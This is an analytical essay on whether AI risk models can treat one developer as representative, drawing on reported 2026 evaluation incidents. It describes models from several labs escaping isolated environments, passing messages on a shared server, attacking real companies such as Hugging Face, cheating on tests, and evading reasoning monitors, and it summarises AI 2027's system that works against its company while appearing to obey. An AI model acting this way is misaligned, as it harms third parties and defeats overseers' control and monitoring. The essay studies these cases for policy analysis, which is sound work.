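OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models escaped an environment the company had tried to isolate, left messages for one another on a shared server, and attacked Hugging Face in search of answers. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but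 a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open.

In a statement to CNN that Willison (2026) quotes, Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's three cases had the same cause. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Google's Gemini model got into real systems by guessing passwords or using login details it found in public.

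| Developer | How its models got online | What they did when a target looked real | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out of an isolated environment | Some carried on and some refused | Disclosed its role a day after discovering it, paused some training, and brought in two outside investigators |
| Anthropic | Used a connection left open by mistake | One model carried on, one decided it was in a simulation, and one stopped | Disclosed three cases within a week, stopped its cybersecurity tests, and brought in an outside investigator |
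| Meta | Used a connection left open by mistake | Meta gave no details | Confirmed the case in early August |
| Google | Used a connection left open by mistake | Stopped | Contacted the affected companies, and confirmed the cases in September after a newspaper reported them |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue, so these were not four independent failures of containment. A supplier's mistake can affect several customers even if their models have nothing in common.

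The models' behaviour is better evidence. Models that different companies had trained separately attacked the same real target when they could reach it, though Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds evidence that doesn't depend on Irregular. It reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity tests.

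OpenAI and Anthropic also found a similar cause. Many of their models kept trying when they couldn't solve a task by permitted means. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. Two of the cases Anthropic described in July began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and Anthropic has added an unsolvable task to its pre-release tests. Any developer that trains models in a similar way has the same reason to do both.

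A protection that works for one developer may not work for another, though. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, Anthropic concluded that isolating the tests properly would have prevented its accidents. OpenAI had isolated its environment, and its models got out anyway. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors of this kind would have missed its most worrying case, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Models from the same company can also differ. When Anthropic recreated that kind of test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models. The advice to use several layers of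 protection therefore suits every developer, but each one has to check any given layer on its own models.

A single-developer model would have poorly predicted how companies responded to their accidents, which is not a technical question. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't say more about what its model had done, and that it announced a preview of a new coding tool on the day it confirmed the accident. Irregular had told the companies about the problem in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed its cases. Anthropic published enough to correct its own account. In July it said its accidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. An analyst who assumed every developer would investigate as openly as Anthropic or OpenAI would overestimate how much the industry learned.

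### A lead that nobody can close

An analyst could also ignore the followers if they could neither catch up nor do serious harm before the leader finished. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026, so this condition doesn't currently hold.

A clear lead may not be enough to justify modeling only the leader. In Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind still adds to the global risk, even if its danger ends when the leader finishes. If the danger continues after that, an analyst can't leave the follower out, even when the leader is years ahead, unless something stops the follower.

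A lead of a few months could become more decisive once AI systems do most AI research. If they make the leader's research three times as fast, a three-month lead equals nine months of progress at the old pace. But relying on that lead also means relying on the leader's security, because a thief who copies its best model could remove most of the lead in a day.

### A rule that every developer follows

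A model of one lab can represent several labs well if they are under an enforced common rule. In Gan's race model, identical labs under a common rule choose the same pace as a lab with no competitors.

Developers have no such rule yet. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might find it hard to agree. OpenAI has also set its own deadlines for reporting accidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it allows six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. A research lead at the company pointed out that the industry had no common standard for disclosure. An August letter from Senator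 Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. If Congress passed such rules and inspectors enforced them, an analyst could study accident reporting with a single-developer model.

A rule makes developers alike only in what it regulates. Under a shared speed limit, developers that put different amounts of effort into safety would still pose different levels of risk. A government could use a single-developer model to help choose the limit, but not to decide which company to inspect first or to predict whether the developers would accept the limit.

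### Differences that don't change the choice

Suppose strategy A lowers developer i's hazard by a_i and strategy B lowers it by b_i, after counting how each developer responds to the others. If the hazards add up, A is better for the industry when

Σ (a_i − b_i) > 0

If a_i is larger than b_i for every developer, A is better whatever the mix of developers. For instance, isolating a test environment is safer than only telling a model that it has no internet access, whether the developer is Google or DeepSeek. If A is better for some developers and B for others, which is better overall depends on how large each difference is. This is why the ranking of the costly safety method X and the cheap method Y reversed in the earlier example.

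This condition is easier to meet than the others, because the single-developer model only has to rank the strategies correctly, even if its estimate of the risk is wrong. A model that gives a 30 percent probability of catastrophe when the true figure is 50 percent could still rank two kinds of audit correctly. But an analyst has to know something about the other developers to be sure that including them wouldn't change the ranking.

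### Scenarios with a few types of actor

Some scenarios model more than one developer but not all of them. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its rival DeepCent in China. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and the Chinese government eventually brings the country's best researchers together in a group led by DeepCent. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain automates most of its research, and its systems become harder to supervise until one works against the company while appearing to obey.

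The second actor in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a reason to hurry. Cotra assumed that Magma and its competitors would race, whereas *AI 2027* shows how a theft or a change in Chinese policy makes the race worse. The scenario can therefore help with questions about security and diplomacy that a story about Magma alone cannot.

AI 2027 combines most of the American industry into one fictional company, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling out a real one, and keeps its American competitors largely in the background. Two companies were tied for the lead in late 2026, so it is hard to say which one OpenBrain represents. The scenario also can't show what would happen if a more careful American company were only weeks behind. It does give a reason for treating several Chinese developers as one, because the government in the scenario merges their research. In late 2026, however, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot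 and Z.ai were still separate developers.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also has two main actors, but they are governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the United States and China reach an agreement without trusting each other. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

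Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models below a shared limit on capability, which both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years using those systems to work on alignment.

Plan A includes two governments, so it can consider why each would sign an agreement and how each might cheat. China might sign because it is behind, and an enforced tie would improve its position. If the agreement worked, both governments would be under a common rule, and a single-developer model would then be useful for choosing a pace.

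But Plan A combines many American politicians, agencies and companies into one wise government. Astral Codex Ten says that America is assumed to make only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests. Most of those countries join later as observers with little say. In the account, places outside the United States and China that design or make advanced chips are client states on "very short leashes". Taiwan, where TSMC makes such chips, might have its own demands.

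Plan A also depends on differences between developers, because it uses AI systems from other companies and countries to watch each system for signs of misbehaviour. This works best if the systems have different flaws. The accidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that they do, because models from several companies mistook the same real target for part of a test. A system that shares a flaw with the one it is watching might not raise an alarm.

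### Splitting one developer into two

None of these works offers a general way to decide how many types of developer an analysis needs. The following procedure is therefore a suggestion and not an established method:

1. Solve the problem for one developer.
2. Split that developer in two along the line that the policy acts on, and work out how each part would respond.
3. See whether the recommendation changes sign, so that a policy that seemed helpful becomes harmful or a delay that seemed worthwhile no longer is.

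A single-developer model is probably good enough for a decision if adding a second developer wouldn't change the recommendation. Otherwise, the analyst needs to model at least two developers.

Suppose a single developer has a cumulative hazard of 0.6, and a domestic safety rule would lower it by a quarter. The rule looks clearly helpful. Now suppose the developers covered by the rule account for 0.4 of the hazard, and foreign developers for the other 0.2. The rule lowers the covered developers' hazard by 0.1, so it backfires only if it raises the foreign developers' hazard by more than 0.1, which is half its current level. The analyst only has to judge whether the foreign response could be that large.

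The right way to group developers depends on the policy. A domestic law separates the developers it covers from the rest, while a costly safety method separates those that would adopt it from those that wouldn't. A ban on publishing model weights separates open-weight developers from closed ones. Grouping by country would be a mistake for such a ban, because it would put Amazon's open-weight model with OpenAI's closed ones.

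Some decisions need a model with two competing labs, even if the labs are identical. In Gan's model, a single lab should accept a month's delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, because the minimum reduction that justifies the delay is only 0.0025. With two racing labs and the same prize, his formula raises that minimum to 0.05, so each lab would refuse.

Gan's two-country model lets us test the procedure with unequal developers. In his main case, adding a foreign follower reverses the conclusion about a monthly risk ceiling, but not the one about moving chips from serving customers to safety research.

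A model with two types of developer can still leave out important differences within each type. If one type accounts for most of the result, the analyst can split it again, and stop when further splits no longer change the recommendation. Even then, the estimated size of the effect may be wrong, as it was in economists' models with savers and spenders.

### More unknowns than data

A sceptic could object that each added developer brings parameters that nobody can measure. Gan's race model depends on how much a head start helps a lab win, and his two-country model depends on how quickly methods spread abroad. There is little data for estimating such parameters, because nobody has observed a catastrophe of the kind these models describe and the Future of Life Institute has graded only nine companies. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeller could produce almost any result, much as Debreu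 could produce almost any pattern of total demand by choosing suitable households.

Anthropic's accidents show how easily a few cases can mislead. In July, the company noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself after recognising a real target. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later reran that model from various points in the same test, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic did find that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, but it needed other tests to establish this.

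The objection is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts from models with many developers, because such a model can forecast worse than a simple one if the added numbers are badly wrong. But a model with one lab and no deadline also relies on guesses. It assumes that a head start is worth nothing and that followers are harmless, and these assumptions are less believable than a rough range for each.

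An analyst can often choose well without knowing the number, as with the domestic rule. They can also look for a policy that helps whichever guess is right. For example, nobody knows whether a careless follower would remain dangerous after the leader finished. In Gan's model, giving 5 percent of the leader's compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers the global probability of catastrophe in either case, so a government could support that rule without knowing which is true.

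Sometimes no available policy helps in both cases, and even a model with several developers can't show which policy to choose. It can still show which number matters most. A government could fund research on that number, for example by testing how quickly a small team can reproduce a leading company's methods from public information. In the meantime, it could prefer rules that it can easily reverse.
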